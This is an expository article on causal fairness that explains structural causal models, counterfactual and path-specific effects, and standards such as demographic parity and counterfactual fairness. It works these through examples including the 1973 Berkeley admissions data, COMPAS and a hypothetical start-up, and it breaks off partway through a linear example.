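# Individual and group causal fairness: measuring how a protected attribute affects decisions and outcomes along causal paths

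## Background: causal models and protected attributes

Causal fairness is the part of research on fair decision-making that studies whether a protected attribute affects how people are treated, and through which causal paths. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not disadvantage a person in a decision. The decision may come from an admissions committee, a judge, or a computer program that predicts who will repay a loan. Researchers model how the attribute, a person's other characteristics and the decision depend on one another, and then define fairness as the absence of some effect in that model. They disagree about which effect should be absent, and in particular about whether it must be absent for each person or only on average over a group.

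The stock example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. According to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked into the gap in 1975 and found that it largely disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments that turned most people away. (Statisticians call this kind of thing Simpson's paradox: a pattern in pooled data that vanishes or reverses in the subgroups.)

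The six largest departments show how it works. They received about a third of all applications (2,691 from men and 1,835 from women). The figures come from Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, with applicant numbers converted to rounded shares. For example, 31% of the men who applied to the six departments chose department A.

| Department | Share of the men who applied there | Share of the women who applied there | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
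|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, where most applicants of either sex got in. Freedman and colleagues also averaged the departmental admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. This gives a rate of 39% for men and 43% for women, which reverses the gap.

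The claim that Berkeley was fair to women could mean that the university admitted men and women at equal rates, which is false, or that each department did, which is roughly true. It could also mean that no committee would have decided differently about a woman if her form had said "male". That is a claim about what would have happened, which a table of admission rates does not show. Someone who says Berkeley was unfair may have something wider in mind. Bickel and his colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) quotes this passage to argue that the outcome can be unfair even if every committee was unbiased. On this view, sex had already lowered women's chances before the committees read their applications.

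Claims about what would have happened can also be about applicants on average or about each applicant separately. If one department favours men and another favours women, the average effect of sex on the committees' decisions can be zero, as Bhadane and colleagues point out, even though neither department treats its applicants fairly.

### Structural causal models

Researchers usually express such claims using a structural causal model, a framework the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables U with a probability distribution over them, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from its direct causes and background variables. The model's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. Fairness researchers nearly always assume that following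 the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, write a simplified Berkeley this way. Let A be sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), M the field applied to (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and D the admission decision (1 for admitted). Three independent background variables each take a value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. The equations are:

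A = 1 if U_A < 0.5, otherwise 0

M = 1 if U_M < 0.5 + λA, otherwise 0

D = 1 if U_D < 0.1 + αA + βM, otherwise 0

U_M is a person's inclination toward science (a low value means a strong inclination, because of the direction of the inequality), and U_D is the impression they left at interview. The number λ measures how far social pressure tilts men toward science and women away from it, β measures how much easier it is to get into science, and α measures how much the committees themselves favour men. The gap between men's and women's admission rates is then α + λβ. If the committees ignore sex (α = 0), with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points, close to the actual gap in the six largest departments. But the gap is also 14 points if the committees favour men in every field, with α = 0.14 and λ = 0. The overall gap therefore cannot show which case describes Berkeley.

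The graph contains less information than the equations. An arrow from A to D means only that committees may respond to sex, since α could be zero. A causal graph expresses assumptions by omitting arrows, so leaving this one out would assume that committees do not respond to sex.

A unit is one setting of all the background variables, and it represents one person at one time. Once the unit is fixed, the equations determine everything else, including which field the person applies to and whether they get in. The only randomness in the model is in which unit one is looking at.

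### Seeing and setting

An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the equation for the variable A with the fixed value a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Conditioning on A=a instead selects the people who already have that value, so it also picks up whatever characteristics tend to go with it.

Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equations, in which A is, for the moment, just a number:

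Z = U_Z

A = Z + U_A

Y = A + Z + U_Y

(They use general coefficients; here all of them are 1, and the background variables are independent standard normal variables.) Suppose we observe that A = 2. On average, half of that is due to Z, so the expected value of Z is 1 and the expected value of Y is 2 + 1 = 3. Now suppose we set A to 2. This removes the second equation, so A carries no information about Z, and the expected value of Y is 2. The extra 1 in the first calculation comes from A's association with Z and is not an effect of A.

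In the simplified Berkeley model there is no such Z, so seeing and setting give the same admission rates. That is a feature of the model, and someone has to argue for it. (What it could even mean to set a person's race or sex is a dispute of its own.)

### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same unit under a different intervention. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) follow Pearl in computing it in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

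Suppose a model has one equation, X = A + U, where X is a test score, A is a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, and U is everything else that affects the score. Ruth has A = 1 and scored 5.

1. Abduction: infer the background variable from what one has observed. Since 5 = 1 + U, Ruth's U is 4.
2. Action: change the attribute, setting A to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute, keeping the inferred U. The score is 0 + 4 = 4.

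So Ruth would have scored 4 had her attribute been different. The first step makes this result specific to Ruth. Without it, we could say only what scores people in general would get with A set to 0.

Usually the evidence does not determine U exactly, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over its values. For example, in the Berkeley model with α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, a woman who applied to arts and humanities and was rejected must have a U_M between 0.5 and 1 and a U_D between 0.1 and 1. If A is set to 1, she would have applied to science if her U_M is below 0.7, which has probability 0.4. Science would have admitted her if her U_D is below 0.8, which has probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Arts and humanities would still have rejected her. The probability that she would have been admitted had she been a man is therefore 0.4 × 0.78, or about 31%.

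The committees in this model ignore sex, so the whole 31% chance comes from the effect of sex on the choice of field. If one changes her sex but keeps her application in arts and humanities, the chance drops to zero. Which number is relevant to fairness depends on whether one counts the path through choice of field as unfair. Path-specific effects separate such paths by measuring only the influence carried along chosen ones.

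### Confounders, mediators and the standard fairness model

Department choice is a mediator, a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. A confounder also affects the decision and is associated with the protected attribute, but is not caused by it. Age would be a confounder if one racial group were younger on average than another and a court treated younger defendants differently. The distinction matters because comparing people of the same age removes a difference that race did not cause, while comparing people with the same value of a mediator removes part of the protected attribute's effect.

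Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template for sorting them, called the standard fairness model. It groups the variables into four nodes: the attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators M and the outcome Y (which may be a decision or a prediction). Arrows run from A to M and Y, from Z to M and Y, and from M to Y. A two-headed arrow joins A and Z, meaning that they may share a hidden cause. Analysts don't have to work out how the variables within a group affect one another, and Z, M or both may be empty. In the Berkeley example, Z is empty and M is department choice.

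The other example is COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Here A is race, Z contains age and gender, and M contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. Non-white people were 9 percentage points more likely to get a high-risk classification. With the template, we can ask how much of that gap comes from race being associated with age and gender, how much from race affecting criminal records and charges, and how much from race directly.

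Classifying a variable as a confounder or a mediator is itself an assumption, and sometimes a contentious one. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among their examples of confounders. In an example about predicting crime, Kusner and colleagues model neighbourhood as a consequence of race, and so as a mediator, because housing was historically segregated. The second reading seems more plausible for most American cities, but data on who lives where would look the same under both.

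The template also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the mediators and the outcome. In the Berkeley case, this assumption was the first to be challenged. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that an applicant's state of residence, for example, might influence both the department they chose and their chance of admission. Comparing men and women within a department would then be misleading. If only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to some department, for instance, equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias against them.

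Bhadane and colleagues took up the objection and asked whether the Berkeley data could still reveal bias if such hidden variables were allowed. Their test starts from the fact that if committees ignore sex, the decision depends only on the department and the background variables. Some applicants would apply to a given department and be admitted if they were men, and some would apply there and be rejected if they were women. No applicant can belong to both groups, because the department and the background variables, and therefore the decision, would be the same in both cases. Hence the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and were admitted, plus the share of all female applicants who applied there and were rejected, cannot exceed 1. The same holds with the sexes swapped. This assumes that nothing hidden affects both an applicant's sex and the other variables.

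The data for the six largest departments satisfied these inequalities in all of a million simulated draws. Models with and without bias can both account for the figures, so Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness here is "undecidable". But the test could not have detected bias in these data. For each of the six departments, the share of men who applied there and the share of women who applied there add up to less than 45%, so the inequalities would hold even if every committee had admitted every man and no woman. Bickel's reassuring conclusion about the committees thus depends on there being no important hidden variable of Kruskal's kind, which the admission counts cannot show.

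### Three standards that need no causal model

Much of the work on fair algorithms avoids these assumptions by defining fairness without any causal model.

The simplest standard, unawareness, requires that the decision rule not use the protected attribute. But other variables can be proxies for it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that race.

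Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across the groups: P(D=1 | A=0) = P(D=1 | A=1). This requirement holds however qualifications are distributed in each group (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). Berkeley's overall figures violate it. If the applications and the number of people each department admitted had stayed the same, the university could have met it only by admitting women at higher rates than men in at least some departments.

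Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a rule should treat similar people similarly. Any two people who are close on a measure of distance chosen for the task must get similar predictions. Choosing the measure is the hard part. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

This rule is usually called "individual fairness", so it is easily confused with an individual causal effect. The rule compares different people, while an individual causal effect compares one person with the same person under a changed attribute. Kusner and colleagues stress that these comparisons are substantially different, as the test-score model illustrates. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores 5 or more. Ruth has A = 1 and a score of 5, so her U is 4. Clara has A = 0 and also scored 5, so her U is 5. If similarity means having similar scores, the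 college has treated them as Dwork's rule requires, since both get in. Yet Ruth would have scored 4 with A = 0, and the college would have turned her down. Clara's admission doesn't show what would have happened to Ruth with A = 0, because the two differ in U.

The two ideas can be brought closer together. Loftus and colleagues observe that statisticians often estimate a causal effect by matching each person with someone from the other group who is similar in characteristics that the attribute does not affect, and that Dwork's distance measure could be used to match people in the same way. In the example, that would mean comparing people on U instead of on their scores, and Ruth and Clara would no longer count as equals. But nobody observes U, and working it out from a score requires the equation X = A + U or some other causal model.

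## Average effects, subgroup effects and effects on one person

The college would have rejected Ruth if her attribute had been different, which is an effect on one person. Studies of discrimination more often average such effects over many people, and the result depends heavily on which people are included.

Let D_1 be the decision a person would get under do(A=1), and D_0 the decision the same person would get under do(A=0). The total effect of the attribute on person u is D_1(u) − D_0(u). It is called "total" because it includes every causal path from the attribute to the decision, direct or through mediators. If 1 stands for admission and 0 for rejection, the effect is 1 for someone who would be admitted only with A = 1, −1 for someone who would be admitted only with A = 0, and 0 for someone who would get the same decision either way.

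In the simplified Berkeley model with committees that ignore sex (α = 0, λ = 0.2, β = 0.7), a woman with U_M = 0.6 and U_D = 0.5 would apply to arts and humanities and be rejected, since U_D is above 0.1. As a man, the same person would apply to science, since U_M is below 0.7, and be admitted, since U_D is below 0.8. The effect of being a man is therefore 1 for this person. Someone with U_M = 0.3 would apply to science either way, so for them the effect is 0.

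The effect is 1 for applicants with U_M between 0.5 and 0.7 and U_D between 0.1 and 0.8. These applicants make up 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all applicants. Nobody in this model has an effect of −1, so the average effect is 14 percentage points.

### The same effects with different weights

The average effect for a narrower group uses the same unit-level effects and leaves out the people who don't belong to the group. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this works for any group one can describe. If E is the description, then

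P(D_1=1 | E) − P(D_0=1 | E) = Σ_u [D_1(u) − D_0(u)] × P(u | E)

The term in square brackets is the effect on one unit. It comes from the model's equations and does not depend on E. The last term is the weight, the probability that a person who fits the description is unit u. Finding these weights is the abduction step of a counterfactual calculation. Only the weights change from one level to the next.

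At the population level, E is empty and everyone counts. One can then restrict the average to people with A=a, to people with given confounders Z=z, or to people with a full observed profile, meaning particular values of the attribute, the confounders and the mediators. At the last level all the weight falls on a single unit. The Berkeley model has no confounders, but it shows how much the other levels can differ:

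| People included | Average effect of being a man on the chance of admission |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 14 points |
| Women | 14 points |
| Women who applied to science | 0 points |
| Women who applied to arts and humanities | 28 points |
| Women who applied to arts and humanities and did not get in | 31 points |
| The person with U_M = 0.6 and U_D = 0.5 | 100 points |

The first two rows match because sex is unrelated to U_M and U_D in this model. Women who applied to science would also have done so as men, and the committees ignore sex, so nothing would change for these women.

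The 31 points are the 31% chance from the earlier counterfactual calculation, which uses a profile that includes the decision itself. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that such effects have long been known by other names. For people with A = 0 who did not get in, the average effect is the probability that they would have got in with A = 1, which Pearl calls the probability of sufficiency. For people with A = 1 who got in, it is the probability that they would not have got in with A = 0, which is called the probability of necessity. In the Berkeley model, about 25% of all the women who were rejected would have got in as men, and about 24% of all the men who got in would have been rejected as women.

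### A start-up that hires men and women at the same rate

In the Berkeley model, being a man never hurts anyone. When the attribute helps some people and hurts others, an average can come out at zero. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a start-up company that hires on the basis of sex, age and education. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let Z be 1 for older applicants and 0 for younger ones. An applicant's chance of getting the job is

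0.2 × (A + Z − 2AZ) + (1/6) × PhD

where PhD is 1 for the 30% of applicants who have a doctorate and 0 for the rest. Doctorates are equally common among men and women of all ages, and on average they add 5 points to everyone's chance. The expression in brackets is 1 for younger men and older women, and 0 for younger women and older men. This gives the following chances:

| Applicants | Chance as a woman | Chance as a man | Effect of being a man |
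|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
| Older | 25% | 5% | −20 points |

Half of all applicants are older, so the average effect over the population is exactly zero.

The average effect among women is different because age and sex are correlated in this model. A hidden variable makes some applicants more likely to be both male and older, so 58.7% of the women are younger. Being a man would therefore raise women's chance of a job by an average of 0.587 × 20 − 0.413 × 20, or about 3.5 points. (Plečko and Bareinboim print 3.6. They present these figures as direct effects, which equal the total effects here because sex influences only the decision.) Among men the proportions are reversed, so being a man lowers their chance by about 3.5 points on average.

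None of this shows up in the company's hiring rates, which are about 13% for both sexes and so satisfy demographic parity. Plečko and Bareinboim explain such cases by splitting the gap between two groups' rates into two parts:

P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | A=0) = [P(D_1=1 | A=0) − P(D_0=1 | A=0)] + [P(D_1=1 | A=1) − P(D_1=1 | A=0)]

The first bracket is the effect among women, who get jobs at a rate of 13.3% but would get them at a rate of 16.7% if the company treated them as men. The second bracket compares men with women whom the company treats as men. It is about −3.5 points, just large enough to cancel the first, because the men are older on average and the company dislikes older men. The second bracket isn't an effect of sex on anybody, since it compares different people under the same treatment.

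### The power of a measure

Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure of discrimination more powerful than another if, in every model, the second is zero whenever the first is zero. (A measure must also be zero whenever the kind of discrimination in question is absent, to avoid false positives.) Age-specific effects are more powerful than the population average in this sense. If sex makes no difference at any age, it makes no difference on average. But the average can be zero when the age-specific effects are not, as at the start-up, where sex makes a difference of 20 points at both ages, in opposite directions.

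By the same reasoning, unit-level effects are the most powerful, followed by effects for a full profile, for given confounders, for people with A=a, and for the population. Ranking effects for given confounders above effects for people with A=a depends on the standard fairness model. Under that model, once we know an applicant's age, also knowing their actual sex doesn't help us predict how they would fare as a man or as a woman. The effect among women is therefore an average of the age-specific effects, so it must be zero if they all are.

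A more powerful measure can also help an employer. In a second version of the start-up example, men have a 10-point advantage, but only among applicants whose education is below a certain level. The average effect is about 9 points, so the company does discriminate against women. In court, the company argues that it mostly cares about highly educated applicants and treats men and women in that group equally. The effect in that group is indeed zero, which only the narrower measure can show. The court must decide whether this is a good defence.

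More powerful measures need stronger assumptions, and analysts generally cannot determine unit-level effects from data on decisions, so the most powerful measure is not always the best choice.

Even the 20-point effect among younger applicants is an average. Suppose the start-up decides the way the Berkeley committees do, hiring an applicant if a background variable U_D, between 0 and 1, is below the applicant's chance of getting the job. Then younger applicants without a doctorate would get the job as men if their U_D is below 0.2, but would never get it as women. So one in five of them would get the job only as a man, and sex makes no difference for the rest.

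### When no subgroup reveals the effect

In the start-up, anyone who thinks to look at age will find the discrimination. Loftus and colleagues describe a simpler model in which there is nothing to look at. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss. If U = 1, the decision equals A, and if U = 0, it equals 1 − A:

| U | Share of people | Decision with A = 0 | Decision with A = 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
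| 1 | one half | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | one half | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Half the people with A = 0 get a favourable decision, and so do half the people with A = 1. The average effect is zero, but changing the attribute would reverse the decision for every person.

One can picture a college with two admissions readers. The first admits every man and no woman, the second admits every woman and no man, a coin toss determines who reads each application, and nobody keeps a record of it. U is then the identity of the reader. (This is a story about the model and isn't meant to be realistic, though milder versions of it seem possible wherever decision-makers have different prejudices.)

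Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used the same example in *Capuchin* while looking for a standard that detects cancellation without relying on individual counterfactuals. Applicants to a college choose between two departments at random. Department A admits only qualified men, and department B admits only qualified women. If half of all applicants are qualified, a quarter of each sex gets in, so sex has no effect on the overall admission rate. Their standard, interventional fairness, also requires sex to have no effect when the other observed variables are set to any fixed values. Setting everyone's department to A reveals the bias, because half the men and none of the women would get in.

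They argue that this standard is "the strongest notion of fairness that is testable from data", but concede that the coin-toss model passes it because the model has no other observed variable to set. The standard would have detected the bias if the college had recorded who read each application.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) sorts people by how they respond to the attribute, in a model containing only a binary attribute and a binary decision. There are four possible types: people who would get in either way, people who would get in neither way, people who would get in only with A = 1, and people who would get in only with A = 0. The average effect is the share who would get in only with A = 1 minus the share who would get in only with A = 0. These shares are 14% and 0% in the Berkeley model, and 50% each in the coin-toss model. An average effect of zero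 means that the two shares are equal, but they need not be zero.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed their own standard with this kind of cancellation in mind. They note that a rule with an average effect of zero might discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half. They describe the objection that no such balancing happens in practice as "just a counterfactual claim in disguise", and would rather make the counterfactual assumptions openly.

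Their standard, counterfactual fairness, requires that for every observed profile (X=x, A=a), every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_a = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X=x, A=a)

Here Ŷ_a is the prediction under do(A=a), and X contains everything observed about the person apart from A. Both sides condition on the same actual facts, so they describe the same person. The left side is the distribution of the prediction as things are, and the right side is the distribution had the attribute differed, computed by abduction, action and prediction. For a yes-or-no prediction, meeting the standard means that the average effect must be zero for every full profile.

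The college that admits everyone with a score of at least 5 violates it, as Ruth's case shows. A college that admitted everyone with U of at least 4 would satisfy the standard, since changing Ruth's attribute does not change her U. (Building such a rule from data is a separate task.)

If the college with two readers records only each applicant's sex and the decision, X is empty. A woman's chance of admission is one half, the chance that her application went to the reader who admits women. Had she been a man, her chance would also have been one half, the chance that her application went to the reader who admits men. The two chances are equal for men as well, so the college is counterfactually fair, even though it would have reversed every decision had the applicant's sex been different.

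In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues also describe a stricter version:

P(Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a′ | X=x, A=a) = 1

The stricter version requires the prediction itself to stay the same with probability 1. In the college with two readers, that probability is 0, which is the largest possible violation.

Calling a standard "individual-level" may therefore mean either that a person's chances, given everything observed about them, would be the same with a different attribute, or that the person's actual decision would be the same. Kusner and colleagues call their main definition individual-level, and Plečko and Bareinboim complain in their lecture slides that the paper can be read either way. The first meaning seems to be the intended one, since the supplement describes the main definition as equality "in distribution" and reserves equality of the predictions themselves for the stricter version.

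Salimi and colleagues use the coin-toss example to criticize counterfactual fairness, and their point is correct as far as it goes. Loftus and colleagues, the same four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, use the example to show that a rule can pass a group-level test while discriminating against individuals. But when nothing else is observed, the rule in the example also satisfies counterfactual fairness.

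Lotteries provide one argument for the weaker definition. Suppose a college admits people by lottery, and each applicant would have had a different draw had their sex been different. Some applicants would then have got a different result, so the lottery violates the stricter definition. Kusner and colleagues doubt that adding independent randomness of this kind is unfair, which is one reason they prefer the weaker definition. However, the weaker definition also permits the case of the two readers.

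### When the two standards coincide

The stricter version implies the weaker one, because predictions that are certain to be equal have the same distribution. Fawkes and Evans show that the converse holds only if the conditioning set includes the decision. Their counterexample is again the coin-toss model.

If we condition on the decision, the left side of the definition gives probability 1 to what actually happened. The right side can match it only if the same thing would certainly have happened with a different attribute. For example, suppose the college with two readers admitted a woman. Her application must have gone to the reader who admits women, so her chance of admission, given what happened, is 1 as a woman and 0 as a man, and the two sides differ.

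The two standards therefore coincide for any prediction that a fixed formula computes from the observed A and X, because conditioning on the inputs also fixes the output. This covers most of the software that people worry about, such as a program that calculates a credit score from an application form. The standards can differ when the decision also depends on something unrecorded, like a reader's prejudices, or when it involves chance. The coin-toss objection is thus more serious for someone auditing human decisions than for someone designing a formula.

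The standards also coincide if the observed facts determine all the relevant background variables, as Ruth's score and attribute determine her U. Kusner and colleagues give a looser condition, that the prediction be a deterministic function of U and X. This is enough for the predictors they build, which use only the parts of X that the attribute does not affect, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose X is a box on the form that repeats the applicant's sex, and the two readers look at the box. The decision is then a deterministic function of U and X, but X provides no information about U, and the college still passes one test and fails the other.

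Conditioning on the decision closes the gap, but Kusner and colleagues leave it out of the definition because they want to design predictors, and it makes no sense to use a prediction as evidence about a person's background variables before anyone has decided how to make the prediction. They accept that the probability of sufficiency, which does condition on the decision, is useful for assessing decisions that an institution already makes. For a rejected woman, it is the probability that she would have been admitted had she been a man.

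The choice of conditioning set also underlies a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the Berkeley example, if no hidden variables confound the relationships, every counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity. Averaging the definition over all profiles shows that women would have been admitted at the same rate had they been men. Without confounding, this is also the rate at which men are admitted.

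Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair, and that the two standards are therefore more or less equivalent. Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejected this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva pointed out that for any predictor satisfying demographic parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

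The example of the college with two readers supports part of each side's argument. When X is empty and nothing confounds the attribute, counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are the same condition, and the college meets both. If the college starts recording who read each application, X contains U. Men and women still get in at equal rates, but counterfactual fairness fails, because changing an applicant's sex would change their chance of admission from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Silva is therefore right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. But the college went from meeting counterfactual fairness to failing it only because it recorded more information, without changing how it treats applicants.

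### Comparing people with the same score

A tempting way to get closer to the individual is to compare people who share the same observed characteristics under the two interventions:

E[Ŷ | do(A=a), X=x] − E[Ŷ | do(A=a′), X=x]

This differs from the similar-looking effect for a full profile in the order of the steps. For a profile effect, one selects people by their actual characteristics and then changes the attribute for those same people. Here, one sets the attribute first and then selects the people with X=x. If the attribute affects X, the intervention changes which people have X=x.

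Kusner and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the test-score equation X = A + U and the prediction Ŷ = λU, where λ is any number other than zero. The prediction depends only on U, which the attribute A does not influence, so no one's prediction would change if their attribute did. But the attribute seems to have an effect when we compare predictions at the same score, X=x, under two interventions. Under do(A=a), the people with X=x have U = x − a and the prediction λ(x − a). Under do(A=a′), the people with X=x have U = x − a′ and the prediction λ(x − a′). The difference is λ(a′ − a), which the paper prints with the opposite sign.

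When λ = 1 and the score is 5, this is the earlier comparison between Ruth and Clara, and the difference of −1 is just the gap between their values of U.

The comparison can also miss an effect on one person. Suppose the prediction is the test score, Ŷ = X. Everyone with a score of 5 then has a prediction of 5, whichever value we give the attribute, so the difference is zero. Yet Ruth's prediction would have dropped from 5 to 4 if her attribute had been different.

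This matters in practice because people often compare the two groups at equal test scores, and the formula gives the same result as that comparison when nothing confounds the attribute. Kusner and colleagues accept it as a valid comparison between people. But it doesn't show what would have happened to any one person with a different attribute because, as Loftus and colleagues stress, nobody's X would stay fixed if their attribute changed.

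There is no such problem if the attribute does not affect X. In the start-up, changing an applicant's sex would not change their age, so the younger applicants are the same people under both interventions. The 20-point effect among them is therefore an average of effects on individuals.

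## Effects along chosen causal paths

The total effect combines everything the attribute does to a decision, so a harm and a benefit can cancel out within a single person. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a company that sets salaries partly by performance. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, M an employee's performance and Y their salary:

M = −A + U_M

Y = A + M + U_Y

Suppose a company's employees perform one unit better as women than they would as men, which should earn them one unit more. But the executive who sets salaries has a subconscious bias and pays men one unit extra for the same performance. Changing an employee's sex would therefore not change their salary, so the company satisfies even the stricter version of counterfactual fairness although it underpays women for their work.

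The total effect is zero for every employee, so looking at narrower groups doesn't help. The analysis has to separate the causal paths, which are the routes that follow the arrows from one variable to another. The direct path from sex to salary adds 1 to a man's salary, and the path through performance subtracts 1. Separating the paths requires a graph that shows them. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, note that researchers who study effects along different paths often assume the complete causal graph.

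### Natural direct and indirect effects

In 2001 Pearl defined two effects that separate the direct path from the paths through mediators. His approach changes the attribute the decision-maker sees but keeps the mediators as they would have been without the change.

Write M_0 for the value the mediator would take under do(A=0), and D(1, M_0) for the decision if A is 1 but the mediator keeps the value M_0. In the Berkeley example, D(1, M_0) is the decision about an applicant whom the committee treats as a man but who applies to the field they would have chosen as a woman. This is a nested counterfactual, meaning that one counterfactual (the field) sits inside another (the decision). The two effects of changing A from 0 to 1 are:

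Natural direct effect = P(D(1, M_0)=1) − P(D_0=1)

Natural indirect effect = P(D(0, M_1)=1) − P(D_0=1)

The indirect effect is instead the change in the committee's decision if it still sees a woman but she applies to the field she would have chosen as a man.

In the Berkeley model with committees that ignore sex, the person with U_M = 0.6 and U_D = 0.5 applies to arts and humanities as a woman and is rejected. If the committee took her for a man, it would still reject her, so the direct effect on her is 0. If she applied to science, as she would have done as a man, she would be admitted, so the indirect effect on her is 1.

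For COMPAS, the natural direct effect of race is how much predicted risk would change if the program treated white defendants as non-white but their criminal records stayed the same.

An effect is called "natural" when each person's mediators take the value they would have had anyway. A controlled direct effect instead sets the mediators to the same value for everyone, for example by having all applicants apply to science. It is narrower because it measures the effect only at that value, and its size can differ from one department to another.

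If the causal model is right, a nonzero natural direct effect shows that the decision rule uses the attribute. But a rule can use the attribute even when the effect is zero. For example, the start-up that favours younger men and older women uses sex in every hiring decision, yet the natural direct effect over the whole population is zero.

### Why the two effects need not add up

One might expect the direct and indirect effects to sum to the total effect. They do in the Berkeley model, but only because the committees' preference for men, if they have one, is the same in every field. Plečko and Bareinboim mention another admissions equation that fits the same causal graph:

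D = 1 if U_D < 0.1 + βAM, otherwise 0

Here applicants gain an advantage only if they are men and apply to science. With β = 0.7, and with half of all applicants choosing science as women and 70% as men, the chances of admission are:

| How the committee sees the applicant | Whose choice of field | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| As a woman | The choice they would make as a woman | 10% |
| As a man | The choice they would make as a woman | 45% |
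| As a woman | The choice they would make as a man | 10% |
| As a man | The choice they would make as a man | 59% |

The natural direct effect is 35 points and the natural indirect effect is zero, but the total effect is 49 points. The other 14 points come from people who would get in only if both their perceived sex and the field they applied to changed. The person with U_M = 0.6 and U_D = 0.5 is one of them. She would still be rejected if she applied to science as a woman or were taken for a man in arts and humanities, but a man who applied to science with the same interview would get in. Statisticians call this an interaction between the attribute and the mediator.

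The effects still sum exactly to the total if one makes the changes one after the other. Changing what the committee sees adds 35 points, and then changing the field adds another 14. In general, the total effect is the natural direct effect of going from 0 to 1 minus the natural indirect effect of going back from 1 to 0. Here the indirect effect of going back is 45 − 59 = −14 points, so the total effect is 35 − (−14) = 49 points.

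But the split depends on which change comes first. If the field changes first, that step adds nothing and the committee's view of the applicant accounts for all 49 points. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two orders, which here gives a direct effect of 42 points and an indirect effect of 7. The average treats both orders alike, but it is a convention for dividing up the interaction, and the 7 points are not the effect of any single change. Unless there is no interaction, any figure for "the share of the gap due to direct discrimination" depends on a choice of this kind.

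### Effects along any set of paths

Most decisions involve more than one mediator, and some of the paths through them may seem fair and others unfair. A path-specific effect is the effect carried only by a chosen set of paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, set out how to compute one. In outline:

1. Draw a value for every background variable. Both of the worlds below use these same values.
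2. Compute the baseline world. Set A to its original value a and work through the equations in causal order, so that each variable comes after its causes.
3. Go through the equations again in the same order, with A changed to a′. Wherever an equation needs an input, use the changed value if the arrow from that input is on a chosen path, and the baseline value otherwise.
4. Compare the decisions. For a group-level effect, repeat this for many draws and take the average.

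Their example is a college that sees only an applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared applicants are and how they score on the test. Preparation affects the score too. Suppose we want only the effect that runs from race through opportunities straight to the test score, and from there to the decision:

| Variable | Baseline world | World with the change along the chosen path |
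|---|---|---|
| Race | a | a′ |
| Opportunities | Follow from a | Follow from a′ |
| Preparation | Follows from baseline opportunities | Follows from baseline opportunities |
| Test score | Follows from baseline opportunities and preparation | Follows from changed opportunities and baseline preparation |
| Decision | Follows from a and the baseline score | Follows from a and the changed score |

The committee still sees race a in the last row, because the arrow from race to the decision is not on the chosen path. Preparation also stays the same, even though the applicant's opportunities have changed. The applicant therefore has the test coaching of one group and the learning of another. This unusual combination isolates what the test measures apart from preparation.

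A linear model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Let Q be an applicant's schooling, T a test result and Ŷ a score that a college uses to rank applicants:

Q = −2A + U_Q

T = −3A + 1.5Q + U_T

Ŷ = A + 2Q + T

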